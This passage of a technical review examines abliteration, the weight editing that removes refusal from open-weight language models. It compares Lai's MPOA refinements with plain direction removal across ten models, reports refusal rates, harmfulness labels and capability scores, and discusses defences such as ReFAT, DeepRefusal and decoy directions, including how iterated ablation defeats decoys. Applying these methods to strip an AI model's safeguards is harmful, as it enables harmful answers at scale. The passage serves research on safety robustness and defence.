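Protecting a covariance also protects only the information that varies linearly with the label. The claim that this covers the information a task needs is a conjecture, as *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* acknowledges.

### Protecting inputs instead of outputs

So far, every constraint has concerned what a matrix writes. One can instead choose inputs to which the edit must not respond. AlphaEdit, one of the fact-editing methods in the norm-growth experiments, does this. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collected the inputs that an MLP down-projection receives for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and made them the columns of a matrix K₀. They then multiply any proposed change Δ by a projection P that removes the directions these inputs use,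 so that PK₀ = 0 and

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

A null-space constraint requires the edited matrix to give exactly the same output as before for every input in the sample, which is much stronger than preserving a mean. If the first edited layer's output is unchanged on a prompt, the next layer receives the same input as before, so its output is unchanged too, and so on through the network. This only works if the sample includes the inputs at every token of the prompt, because attention moves information between tokens.

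In practice the guarantee is approximate, because a large sample uses nearly every direction at least slightly. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is at most 0.01.

The constraint also protects only what the sample covers. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the new facts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, the method it builds on. But its score for leaving related facts unchanged fell to 67.9%, from 89.5% before editing. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the main results and found that performance deteriorated after around 5,000 edits. Large-scale editing also worsened refusal behavior, and there is little reason to expect a constraint based on a sample of Wikipedia facts to protect it.

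Young describes a public tool that applies the constraint to abliteration, using activations from prompts on which the user wants to preserve the model's behavior. The constraint changes the edit to W from −r rᵀW to −r rᵀWP. For an input t, the constrained edit subtracts only rᵀWPt from the output's component along r, leaving rᵀW(t − Pt).

Suppose rᵀW = (1, 1), harmless inputs all lie along (1, 0), and a harmful prompt produces the input (3, 1). The original matrix writes 4 along r for this prompt. The constrained edit can respond only to the second coordinate, so it removes 1 and leaves 3. If the harmful input were (3, 0), the edit would remove nothing. Young warns that this kind of overlap could block the removal of refusal and considers it likely in newer models, but he didn't test the method.

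AlphaEdit itself solves for a new change under the constraint instead of reducing an existing one. In the example, it could remove all 4 units by making the edit respond four times as strongly to the second coordinate. If a harmless prompt outside the sample has a nonzero second coordinate, the edit would then disturb it four times as much.

Some evidence suggests that protection can work despite overlap. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used a null-space constraint to add refusal at run time. It trained a linear map to output nearly zero from activations on benign prompts and the refusal vector from activations on malicious ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around refusals) that failed rose from 48% to 92%, while the average of four utility scores barely changed, from 67.1 to 67.3. Adding the refusal vector on every prompt stopped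 all the attacks but cut the average utility score to 29.1.

Malicious prompts in this model must therefore produce activations along some directions that benign prompts mostly don't. The same probably holds for the other two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which gave similar results. But Sheng and colleagues worked on the residual stream, and the malicious and benign inputs to a writing matrix may overlap more or less than the activations in the stream do.

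### The choice of harmless prompts

Each of these methods depends on a sample of prompts, and even plain abliteration depends on which harmless prompts go into the harmless mean. If the harmful prompts are about hacking and fraud while the harmless ones are about cooking and travel, the refusal direction will include the difference in topic. Matching the topics should in theory remove much of that difference from the direction.

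*On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) found the reverse in Qwen 3.5 2B. Petrov sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and wrote harmless prompts on the same subjects, such as defensive cybersecurity for the hacking category. For comparison, he used 400 general harmless prompts from a public dataset. He extracted several directions per layer, edited one layer at a time at five strengths, and counted refusals on ten harmful prompts, all of which the original model refused.

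With the general prompts, edits to six layers each removed all ten refusals, and three of them did so at half strength with a KL divergence of 0.005 or less. With the matched prompts, no edit removed more than one refusal.

Petrov's explanation is that matching the prompts cancels most of the difference between the two sets of activations. The remaining difference was about a tenth as long, which he says is too short for the edit to have a noticeable effect. This can only be right if his program didn't scale the direction to length one, as is usual. In that case, a direction a tenth as long would make the edit a hundredth as strong, and the remedy would be to rescale the direction rather than abandon matched prompts.

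Matching might also cancel part of the refusal signal, because harmless questions about hacking may partly activate refusal even when the model answers them. In the three-coordinate example, if the model answers the prompts at (4, 1, 2) and they serve as the harmless set, the difference from the harmful mean is (0, 2, −2). This is 45 degrees away from the original refusal direction, so ablating it removes only half of the harmful mean's component of 3 along the original direction. Noise might also matter, since the same sampling error rotates a short difference more than a long one.

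Petrov's measurements make a completely wrong direction unlikely. He compared the extracted directions with activation differences from 18 pairs of prompts on the same topic, one refused and one answered. The average match was 68.9% for the directions from general prompts and 60.2% for the matched directions after he made them orthogonal to each other. This small gap doesn't obviously explain why one method removed every refusal and the other removed almost none.

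The result comes from ten test prompts and one small model in which three quarters of the layers use a different attention mechanism from ordinary transformers. It doesn't show that matched prompts fail in general. Cristofano also described his harmless set as matched, without saying how, and his edits removed nearly all refusals.

A classifier also found 859 matches between Petrov's 400 general prompts and the harmful categories, with some prompts matching several. Tools that use different harmless sets may therefore remove different directions even when they apply the same formula. Lai's projection doesn't avoid this, because the harmless prompts also determine the mean it protects. In the three-coordinate example, replacing the general harmless mean with the matched one turns his projected direction by about 41 degrees.

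## Measured effects on refusal and capability

Checking whether the refinements reduce the damage requires measuring how often an edited model still refuses and how well it still does other tasks. Lai published such measurements for one model, and Young later published them for ten.

### Lai's scores for Gemma 3 12B

Lai's *Norm-Preserving Biprojected Abliteration* reports scores from the UGI Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models that gives special weight to what they will discuss.

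| Version of Gemma 3 12B | UGI | NatInt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.58 | 18.72 |
| Plain abliteration | 32.08 | 18.64 |
| Biprojected and norm-preserving | 32.61 | 21.33 |

The UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) score depends on both what a model knows about subjects that chat models tend to avoid and whether it will share that knowledge. The leaderboard also rates willingness separately. NatInt (Natural Intelligence) covers general knowledge as well as reasoning. Lai defines neither score, but treats UGI as a measure of how uncensored a model is and NatInt as a measure of reasoning.

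On UGI, plain abliteration gained 12.50 points and the refined edit gained 13.03, so the refinements made almost no difference. Lai's argument for them depends on NatInt, where the plain edit scored 0.08 points below the original model and the refined edit scored 2.61 points above it. By this measure, the plain edit did almost no damage for the refinements to repair. The geometry doesn't predict the refined model's gain either, because projection and row rescaling both aim to keep the edited model close to the original, which should leave its score about the same.

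Lai's explanation is the "safety tax", a finding he credits to Huang and colleagues (2025) that safety training can make models reason worse. He suggests that removing the safety constraint may restore reasoning ability it had suppressed, but says this needs more investigation.

The plain edit is evidence against this explanation. It raised UGI nearly as much as the refined edit did, so it presumably removed about as much of the constraint, but NatInt didn't rise. The explanation works only if the plain edit also released about 2.6 points of ability and then destroyed almost exactly that much, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. Also, any loss of ability from safety training may not come from the refusal direction. Training changes weights throughout the model, and if it overwrote something useful, deleting one direction wouldn't bring that back.

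Noise is a simpler explanation for the 2.61-point difference in NatInt. Lai reports no error bars or repeated runs. If NatInt were the percentage of independent questions answered correctly, the test would need roughly 1,900 questions for that difference to reach two standard errors (fewer if the two models mostly got the same questions right). The refined model was also the best of Lai's several edited versions, and the best of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

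The edit could also have changed the score without changing the model's ability. If the original model declined some questions or lost marks for heavy hedging, a more direct model would score higher with the same knowledge. But plain abliteration should have had this effect too, unless the two edited models answered in different styles.

Even if the gain is real, we can't tell which change caused it. Lai doesn't say how the plain model in the table differed from the refined one. In *Projected Abliteration*, he reports that plain abliteration of Gemma 3 12B produced ungrammatical text unless he first clipped extreme activations. A model producing such text could hardly have matched the original on NatInt, so the plain model probably came from a gentler or better-prepared edit. The refined model combined clipping, high-precision arithmetic, directions taken from other layers, two projections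 and restored row lengths. The table omits Lai's intermediate projected and biprojected versions, whose scores would have shown where the gain appeared. In a later comment, he wrote that he should have taken better notes on his final Gemma model. He recalled measuring the direction at one layer, but the post names two.

### Ten models under the same search

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* has a much better comparison. Young mainly wanted to know whether newer models resist abliteration more than older ones, so he edited an older and a newer release from each of five pairs, giving ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. He ran both the plain refusal direction and MPOA, Lai's combined method, in Heretic 2.0. For each method, he used the same 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts to measure the means, and an automatic search tried 100 combinations of direction, layers and strength. The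 search therefore tuned the plain direction as thoroughly as MPOA.

From each search, Young kept the edit that left the fewest refusals on 100 development prompts, considering only edits with a first-token KL divergence of at most 0.1 on 100 harmless prompts. He then tested the edited model on 972 held-out harmful prompts, with any reasoning mode switched off. He identified refusals using WildGuard, a language model trained to classify answers to such prompts. The table gives the percentage of refusals.

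| Model | Unedited | Plain direction | MPOA | Plain minus MPOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 20.6 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5 | 54.6 | 18.0 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 28.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 49.7 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 | 29.9 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 3.3 |
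| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7 | 32.8 | 6.9 | 25.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 24.5 |

MPOA left fewer refusals than the plain direction in all ten models, with an average refusal rate of 21.5% compared with 52.4%. With 972 prompts, the sampling error on each percentage is about 3 points or less, which is too small to explain any of the gaps except perhaps the one in Olmo-3.1-32B.

The search adds more random variation because it starts from random settings. Young repeated the search with a different random seed for five methods on each of the two smallest models. The refusal rate changed in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. From these, he estimated that refusal rates from two independent searches differ with a standard deviation of 12.9 points, and he treats any difference within two standard deviations, or 25.9 points, as possible search noise.

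Young applies this band to differences between an older and a newer release, but it can also serve as a rough check on differences between methods. Six of the ten gaps are clearly outside the band, three are inside, and the one for Mistral-Small-2409 is right at its edge. The check is rough because both methods used the same seed, and because Young estimated the noise from small models and most of the other models are much larger.

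The band is for judging one model at a time, and ten gaps in the same direction are much stronger evidence than any single gap. If the search noise is independent across models, the average gap of 31 points has a standard error of about 4 points, or about 7 at the upper end of Young's noise estimate. Search noise could easily explain the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo-3.1-32B, but it is very unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

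Olmo-3.1-32B remains an exception. The MPOA searches for Olmo and Qwen3.8-27B chose the same settings because both started with the same random draws and neither later found anything better. These settings left 14.0% of refusals in the Qwen model and 65.0% in the Olmo model, so poor settings alone don't explain Olmo's result. Olmo uses output normalisation, but a version of MPOA corrected for this reduced refusals by only another 7.5 points. Arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), Heretic's default method, left 10.8%, so most of Olmo's refusals can be removed.

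An answer that isn't a refusal can still be harmless or useless, so Young also labeled harmful answers with a separate classifier from HarmBench, a set of tests for harmful behavior. By this measure too, MPOA had a larger effect than the plain edit in all ten models. On average, the classifier labeled 60.4% of answers harmful after MPOA and 34.4% after the plain edit. The two measures can differ considerably. After MPOA, Qwen3.8-27B refused only 14.0% of the prompts, but the classifier labeled only 48.6% of its answers harmful.

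### Why MPOA removed more refusals

Restoring the row lengths can leave part of the refusal direction in place, yet MPOA removed more refusals in Young's tests. The limit on KL divergence probably explains this. If projecting out the harmless mean reduces an edit's effect on ordinary answers, the search can use a stronger edit before it reaches the limit.

Some of the search records fit this explanation. In three of the eight larger models, no setting the search tried for MPOA exceeded the limit of 0.1, while at least one setting for the plain direction did in each of those models. MPOA seems to leave the first token of harmless replies fairly undisturbed even at high strengths.

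The advantage also depends on the limit. Young reports how many of the 100 development prompts a model would still have refused under each method at three limits. The counts below are averages over the ten models.

| Highest KL divergence allowed | Plain direction | MPOA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70.0 | 52.6 |
| 0.1 | 63.2 | 36.0 |
| 0.2 | 44.6 | 30.8 |

The gap is largest at a divergence limit of 0.1, which Young used for the main results. At 0.2, the plain direction left fewer refusals than MPOA in Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the plain direction left 67 and MPOA left 84. A looser limit can't help MPOA in that model, because every MPOA edit found in the search was already within 0.1. Someone willing to accept more divergence would therefore gain less from Lai's refinements, and in some models might do better without them.

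### Limits of keyword counts

The refusal counts at different limits come from Heretic's measure of refusal, which checks whether any of 33 stock phrases appears in the first 100 tokens of a response. The check is fast enough to run thousands of times during a search, but it can miss refusals that use none of the phrases, and it can count a response as a refusal when the model includes one of them in a warning and then answers the question.

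Across 42 models edited with five methods, keyword matching on the first 100 tokens gave a refusal rate only 0.5 points higher than WildGuard's on average, although Young had expected keywords to miss refusals in edited models. In individual models, the two measures differed by an average of 7.0 points, in either direction. When Young checked the whole answer for keywords, the refusal rate was 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, mainly because long answers often contain disclaimers that WildGuard doesn't classify as refusals.

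Editing seems to make keyword matching less reliable. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73 between whole-answer keyword matching and WildGuard on the unedited models, but 0.39 on the edited ones. A second judge model, Qwen3Guard, agreed with WildGuard on the edited models with a kappa of 0.82.

For OLMo-2-32B, the two edits ranked differently under keyword matching and WildGuard. The plain edit looked slightly better by keyword matching, with 32 refusals on 100 development prompts compared with 36 after MPOA. On the held-out prompts, WildGuard classified 3.6% of responses as refusals after MPOA and 33.5% after the plain edit. The prompts differed, so the keywords may not account for the whole reversal. But the HarmBench classifier also labeled far more answers harmful after MPOA, 83.5% compared with 32.0%, which suggests that the keyword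 count was misleading for this model.

A comparison based only on keywords could therefore have put the wrong method ahead in OLMo-2-32B. Keywords can also affect the judged results indirectly, because Young's search used them to choose which edit to keep. Some of the discarded edits, whether plain or MPOA, might have done better with the judge, but nobody has relabeled them to find out.

The judge, WildGuard, may also be wrong. In an earlier study cited by Young, it agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for keyword matching. Nobody has checked WildGuard against human labels on the answers of abliterated models, and Young did no human audit. Small differences between methods could therefore be judging errors. The large gaps are harder to explain this way, since the HarmBench classifier also favored MPOA in every model.

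### Capability after each edit

Young tested every edited model on five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test; GSM8K; IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly; and HumanEval and MBPP, which test Python programming. The capability columns below give the average change across the five, in percentage points. The other columns give two measures of how far each edit moved the model from the original on harmless prompts: first-token KL and whole-answer divergence. Whole-answer divergence is the average drop, from the original model to the edited one, in the natural log of the probability assigned to each token of the original model's answers.

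| Model | Capability, plain | Capability, MPOA | First-token KL, plain | First-token KL, MPOA | Whole-answer divergence, plain | Whole-answer divergence, MPOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.018 | 0.060 | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0.053 | 0.085 | 0.006 | 0.060 |
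| Gemma-2-27B | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.069 | 0.099 | 0.068 | 0.063 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.093 | 0.069 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| OLMo-2-32B | −2.2 | −1.4 | 0.089 | 0.037 | 0.051 | 0.088 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.3 | +0.4 | 0.089 | 0.092 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | −0.2 | −0.9 | 0.099 | 0.049 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.011 | 0.066 |
| Average | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.073 | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.040 |

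The plain edit lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points and MPOA by 0.3. The two methods differ by at most 0.8 points on any model, and neither is consistently ahead. Young notes that even a change of 1 or 2 points on a single benchmark is within noise. These results provide no evidence that MPOA preserves capability better than the plain edit.

As with Lai's NatInt scores, the plain edit did little damage for MPOA to repair. On GSM8K, where Young's 2025 comparison had found one very large loss, the largest loss was only 0.8 points with the plain edit and 2.0 with MPOA. The largest average loss from either method was in OLMo-2-32B, mainly on programming and instruction following. The plain edit lowered that model's scores by 5.6 points on MBPP and 3.5 on IFEval, while MPOA lowered them by 1.8 and 1.3. MPOA did worse on HumanEval, with a loss of 3.0 points compared with 1.2 for the plain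 edit.

Young's other methods did somewhat more damage. Across all 42 edited models, the average change ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. The largest loss was in OLMo-2-32B, where ARA lowered the MBPP score by 13.2 points. ARA's average change over the ten models was −1.2 points.

The plain edit may have caused so little damage partly because it had little effect on refusals. In Gemma-4-31B, it removed no refusals, and the model still lost 1.2 points. In most of the other models, it left many more refusals than MPOA did. MPOA therefore has a practical advantage in this study, since it removed many more refusals for about the same small loss of capability.

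This differs from Lai's aim, which was to keep more capability while removing the same number of refusals. Testing whether MPOA achieves that would require comparing the benchmark scores of a plain edit and an MPOA edit with similar refusal rates. Young instead chose edits with a common limit on divergence. He lists better capability at the same refusal rate among MPOA's advantages, but his experiment didn't test it.

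Two models happen to come close to such a test. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the two edits left 68.3% and 65.0% of refusals in place, and their average capability scores differed by 0.1 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, they left 20.6% and 13.8%, and the scores differed by 0.5 points, with the plain edit ahead. Neither result suggests an advantage for MPOA, but the plain edit did no measurable damage in either model, so there was none for a refinement to avoid. A better test would use models and settings in which plain abliteration clearly reduces capability.

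### Why first-token KL does not settle the question

MPOA removes more refusals for the same KL divergence, but this doesn't show that it preserves capability better, because in the new study, as in Young's 2025 comparison, KL divergence didn't predict capability loss. Across 56 edited models, the rank correlation between first-token KL and the change in capability was −0.03. In the starkest case, the corrected version of MPOA for models that normalise layer outputs lowered Gemma-4-31B's capability scores by an average of 21.4 points at a KL divergence of about 0.06.

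First-token KL measures an edit's effect only at the start of a reply. Replies to simple harmless prompts often open with a predictable word, and an edit can cause errors later in a calculation or in a program's syntax without changing that word. The harmless prompts used in the search were also general instructions, which may not test the same abilities as the benchmarks.

A correlation is also hard to detect here because the search kept only edits with a measured KL of 0.1 or less, so the values span a narrow range. The limit is still useful for excluding edits with much higher divergence, which can certainly break a model, but it is little help in judging which of two permitted edits is safer.

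Whole-answer divergence predicted capability better, with a rank correlation of −0.48. Models that moved further from the original tended to lose more capability. Small changes to each token's probability add up over an answer. After MPOA, Qwen2.5-32B gave each token of the original answers a log-probability that was 0.042 lower on average. The answers averaged about 320 tokens, so the model became about 700,000 times less likely to reproduce a typical answer word for word. A check on the first token would miss most of this change. The new answers aren't necessarily worse, since a good paraphrase also uses different words.

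On this measure, MPOA appears to change the model more than the plain edit does. Its average divergence was 0.040, compared with 0.024 for the plain edit, and it was higher in six of the ten models. The two methods had almost the same average first-token KL, so keeping first-token KL below a common limit didn't equalize the total change to the model's answers.

Some of the extra change is probably intended. Young measured whole-answer divergence on 350 harmless prompts, many taken from a test of safe requests that sound dangerous. The original models sometimes refuse these requests, and abliteration is supposed to change those refusals. Since MPOA removes more refusals, we should expect it to change more of these answers. Ordinary prompts that the original models never refuse would show more clearly how much unwanted change each method causes.

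MPOA succeeded most clearly on Gemma-4-31B, where it removed far more refusals than the plain edit and had lower divergence on both measures. The model also lost less capability, but the 0.7-point difference is within noise. On OLMo-2-32B and Mistral-Small-2409, MPOA also resulted in fewer refusals and a lower first-token KL than the plain edit, but whole-answer divergence was higher.

### Which refinement is responsible?

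Young's MPOA applies projection and row-length restoration together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes. It also uses Heretic's version of both steps, which restores row lengths only approximately and omits Lai's clipping of extreme activations.

Another method in the study removes up to four refusal directions, found by clustering the activations of harmful prompts, and applies both refinements to them. It also left fewer refusals than removing the plain direction in all ten models. The refinements may have helped, but removing several directions could also explain the result. In seven of the ten models it left more refusals than MPOA, so the extra directions brought no consistent benefit.

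The other, J-space ablation, restores row lengths without projecting out the harmless mean. Young ran it only on the two smallest models. It left 52.6% of refusals in Qwen2.5-7B and 73.8% in Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 20.6% and 54.6% for the plain direction. J-space also finds its direction differently, by estimating which activations lead to words associated with refusal. That difference could easily explain the poor result, so the result is weak evidence that restoring row lengths does little by itself.

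Dang and Ngo tested projection alone and found clear benefits in some models, but they didn't edit weights. Weidmann found no benefit in an informal test inside Heretic. Nobody seems to have published a test that restores row lengths while using the ordinary refusal direction, so the evidence for the November refinement by itself is the weakest.

Young also cites a companion benchmark on Qwen2.5 models, which was still in preparation. It compares two versions of Heretic with another abliteration toolkit and with models edited by other people. It reuses the same stored answers for the Qwen2.5 models in both studies, so it wouldn't independently confirm the gaps between the plain direction and MPOA there. According to its title, the rule for choosing an edit can reverse a comparison between tools, which is another reason not to rely on results at a single KL limit.

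The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. Young already has results for the plain edit and for both refinements together, so he would need to add projection alone and row-length restoration alone, using the same search. In the larger models, a search with a refusal direction took a median of 18 minutes on one GPU, so running both new conditions on all eight would take about five hours, plus evaluation time. Repeating each search with several seeds and comparing capability at matched refusal rates would show whether either refinement works as Lai intended.

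## What the refinements mean for open-weight safety

A company that hosts a chat model can filter requests, monitor use and cut off access. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with open weights, where the safeguards have to be in the weights themselves and an attacker can work on them offline for as long as they like. If removing refusal also ruined a model's reasoning, the model would give worse help with everything, including harmful tasks. Such damage is an unintended deterrent, and a refinement that prevents it makes removing refusal more attractive to an attacker.

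Lost capability was a weak deterrent to misuse even before Lai's refinements, because the plain edit usually did little measurable damage. MPOA's main effect was to remove more refusals. Of the eight abliterated models by other people that Young tested, four refused fewer harmful prompts than his own best edit of the same original. For Qwen3.8-27B, the public model refused 1.4% of harmful prompts and his best edit refused 14.0%. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. These public models' average benchmark scores stayed within a point of the originals, so we can't count on lost capability to deter misuse.

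### Willingness and ability

A model that has stopped refusing may still be bad at the harmful task. In Young's main study, WildGuard identified the refusals, and the HarmBench classifier labeled 75.1% of the remaining answers harmful. But an answer can be labeled harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work, and about two thirds of the non-refusals across all his main edits were cut off at the 512-token limit.

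Young cites three studies that separate compliance from competence. In one, removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, abliterated coding models complied with requests to insert vulnerabilities into programs, but model size limited how often they succeeded. Both results make sense if the edit removes a tendency to refuse without adding skill. The harm an edited model can do would then depend mostly on how capable the original was, so preserving capability matters most in the strongest open models.

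The third study used models trained to refuse questions on harmless subjects. Jailbreaking them cut their accuracy by up to 92%. That figure may not apply to weight edits, but the design is useful because researchers can mark answers on harmless subjects right or wrong. It would also test Lai's refinements better than ordinary benchmarks, which consist mostly of questions the original model already answers. Researchers could train a model to refuse mathematics questions, remove that refusal with the plain edit and with MPOA, and compare the accuracy of the two resulting models.

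### What the edit leaves in place

In *Projected Abliteration*, Lai reports that his edited Gemma 3 12B complied with harmful test prompts but still showed awareness of the harm, for example by adding disclaimers. He takes this as confirmation of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token before the reply. At the instruction token, activations for harmful requests that the model answered mostly resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the template token, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. Activations at the instruction token seem to encode mainly whether a request is harmful, and those at the template token whether the model will refuse.

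To test this causally, they computed a direction at each position as a difference of means, then asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request pushed the answer toward "Certainly", and subtracting it from a harmful request produced "No". Adding the refusal direction to a harmless request generally left the answer at "No", and subtracting it from a harmful request did not produce "No".

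In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine of only about 0.1. At that cosine, removing the refusal component shortens the harmfulness vector by about 0.5%. An edit could therefore remove refusal and leave the model's representation of harm almost intact.

Lai's observation fits this, but he gives no counts, and the disclaimers could also come from refusal that the edit failed to remove. Zhao and colleagues have better evidence. After they fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models complied with new harmful requests, but their internal harmfulness scores hardly changed. Fine-tuning changes the weights differently from orthogonalization, so someone would still have to measure those scores in an abliterated model.

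A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. It only classifies the prompt, so other software has to block the request. A company hosting an edited model could install such a filter, but someone running the model at home to get harmful answers would leave it out. The detector also missed many of the harmful requests that the original models had accepted, catching 93.9% in Llama 2 but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. The disclaimers don't make harmful instructions any less usable.

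### Defenses aimed at the refusal direction

Developers can also try to make refusal survive the edit, but defenses designed against harmful fine-tuning don't seem to do this. Young cites a study of Llama 3.1 8B that abliterated a single layer and counted the best of 96 attempts. Abliteration succeeded 79 to 98% of the time against these defenses, compared with 99% with no defense.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReFAT, which removes the refusal direction from a model's activations on some harmful training requests and rewards the model for refusing anyway. ReFAT measures the direction again every four training steps because training changes the activations. It also trains on harmless requests to preserve ordinary behavior.

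The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got harmful answers when Yu and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, averaged over three judge models. Ordinary refusal training used the same data without the ablation.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

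MMLU scores changed by less than one point. The attack was a run-time ablation that, like the affine edit, puts back the harmless average along r. Dang and Ngo found that the affine edit removed refusals at least as well as projection in undefended models. This gives some reason to expect ReFAT to resist a projected direction too, but Yu and colleagues published a year before Lai's posts and tested neither of his edits.

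*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a similar defense, DeepRefusal, which ablates the direction at random during fine-tuning. It uses one direction computed in advance, because directions recomputed during training were unstable and often failed to control refusal. Young reports that DeepRefusal cut attack success by about 95%. The paper also came out before Lai's first post, so its original evaluation could not have covered his refinements.

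Other defenses change the wording of refusals. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trains models to give longer refusals with more content, to try to spread the refusal signal over more dimensions. According to Young, abliteration then reduced refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70 to 80% in the unprotected models. The attack was the standard single-direction edit, which again predates Lai's refinements.

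Training a model on refusals with more varied opening words may have a similar effect. Young cites a 2026 study by Andrey Labunets of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, in which this training spread the refusal-related changes in activations over more dimensions and made ablating a single vector less effective. Projection wouldn't obviously help an attacker here, since the projected direction is still a single vector. But Young mentions only single-vector ablation, and results from one small model are weak evidence.

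#### Decoys

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the refusal mechanism unchanged and distort the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. They repurpose a few MLP neurons that normally contribute little. When an activation has a positive component along the refusal direction, these neurons write a large decoy vector orthogonal to it. Its size grows roughly with the square of the component, so the decoy is much stronger on harmful prompts and the difference of means points mostly along it.

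Suppose the harmless mean is (4, 0, 0), and on harmful prompts the real refusal signal adds 1 along the second axis while the decoy adds 10 along the third. The attacker measures r as (0, 1, 10)/√101. If a later layer writes one unit of real refusal, (0, 1, 0), an edit against r removes only about 1% of it along the second axis. Lai's projection doesn't change r here because r is already orthogonal to the harmless mean.

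In Llama 3 8B, the decoys reduced the success rate of plain run-time ablation from 85% to 1.8%, and that of Heretic's best trial out of 200 from 88.7% to 18%. One optimization run takes about two minutes on a single GPU. The protection is much weaker against an attacker who ablates one direction, measures the next and repeats. That attack succeeded up to 65% of the time, compared with 58% against the best defense that required training.

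Muhamed and colleagues write Heretic's edit as a plain subtraction with adjustable strength. Their formula doesn't restore row lengths, and they don't report testing projection separately. The example suggests that projection would help only if the decoy overlapped with the harmless mean.

#### Making the two kinds of prompt harder to separate

Brugere and colleagues instead try to weaken the signal from which attackers estimate the direction. They train a small adapter to reduce this ratio at many layers:

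d = (distance between the harmful and harmless means along r)² / (harmful variance along r + harmless variance along r)

Other terms in the training objective preserve the model's refusals and its ordinary answers. In a comparison of seven defenses on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, this method had the best average combined score. The five attacks included plain ablation, the affine edit and Heretic. Heretic can apply both of Lai's refinements, but the comparison did not include either as a separate attack.

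Such a test would be worth running, because a low ratio along r doesn't guarantee a low ratio along the projected direction p. In the earlier example, the means were (4, 0) and (3, 2). If both kinds of prompt have a standard deviation of 4 along the harmless mean and 0.5 perpendicular to it, d is about 0.7 along r but 8 along p, because p is perpendicular to the large variation. The projected direction could therefore still separate the two kinds of prompt clearly, although ablating it might not remove refusal.

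Young adds that developers should test these defenses against methods that don't estimate a direction. ARA, for example, removed most of the refusals that MPOA left in Olmo-3.1-32B. He also cites a defense that doesn't try to preserve refusal and instead makes the model give false answers to most hazardous requests. This reduces the edited model's competence on those requests rather than its willingness to answer them, so an edit that preserved the model's other behavior might preserve the false answers too.

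### Edited models in research

Researchers also remove refusal to study behaviors that it may hide. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests whether a model can report a change to its own activations. The experimenters added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They suspected that refusal training had taught models to deny having thoughts or internal states, so they removed the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B, following Arditi and colleagues.

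The edited model reported an injection in 63.8% of the trials that had one, up from 10.8%. It reported the injection and named the right concept in 24.1% of those trials, up from 4.6%. In trials without an injection, false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. They should have risen much more if the edit had only made the model more likely to answer yes. Four other models gave similar results. Fine-tuning models to affirm having internal states, without removing a direction, also raised detection substantially, which supports the suspicion that models learn to deny having such states.

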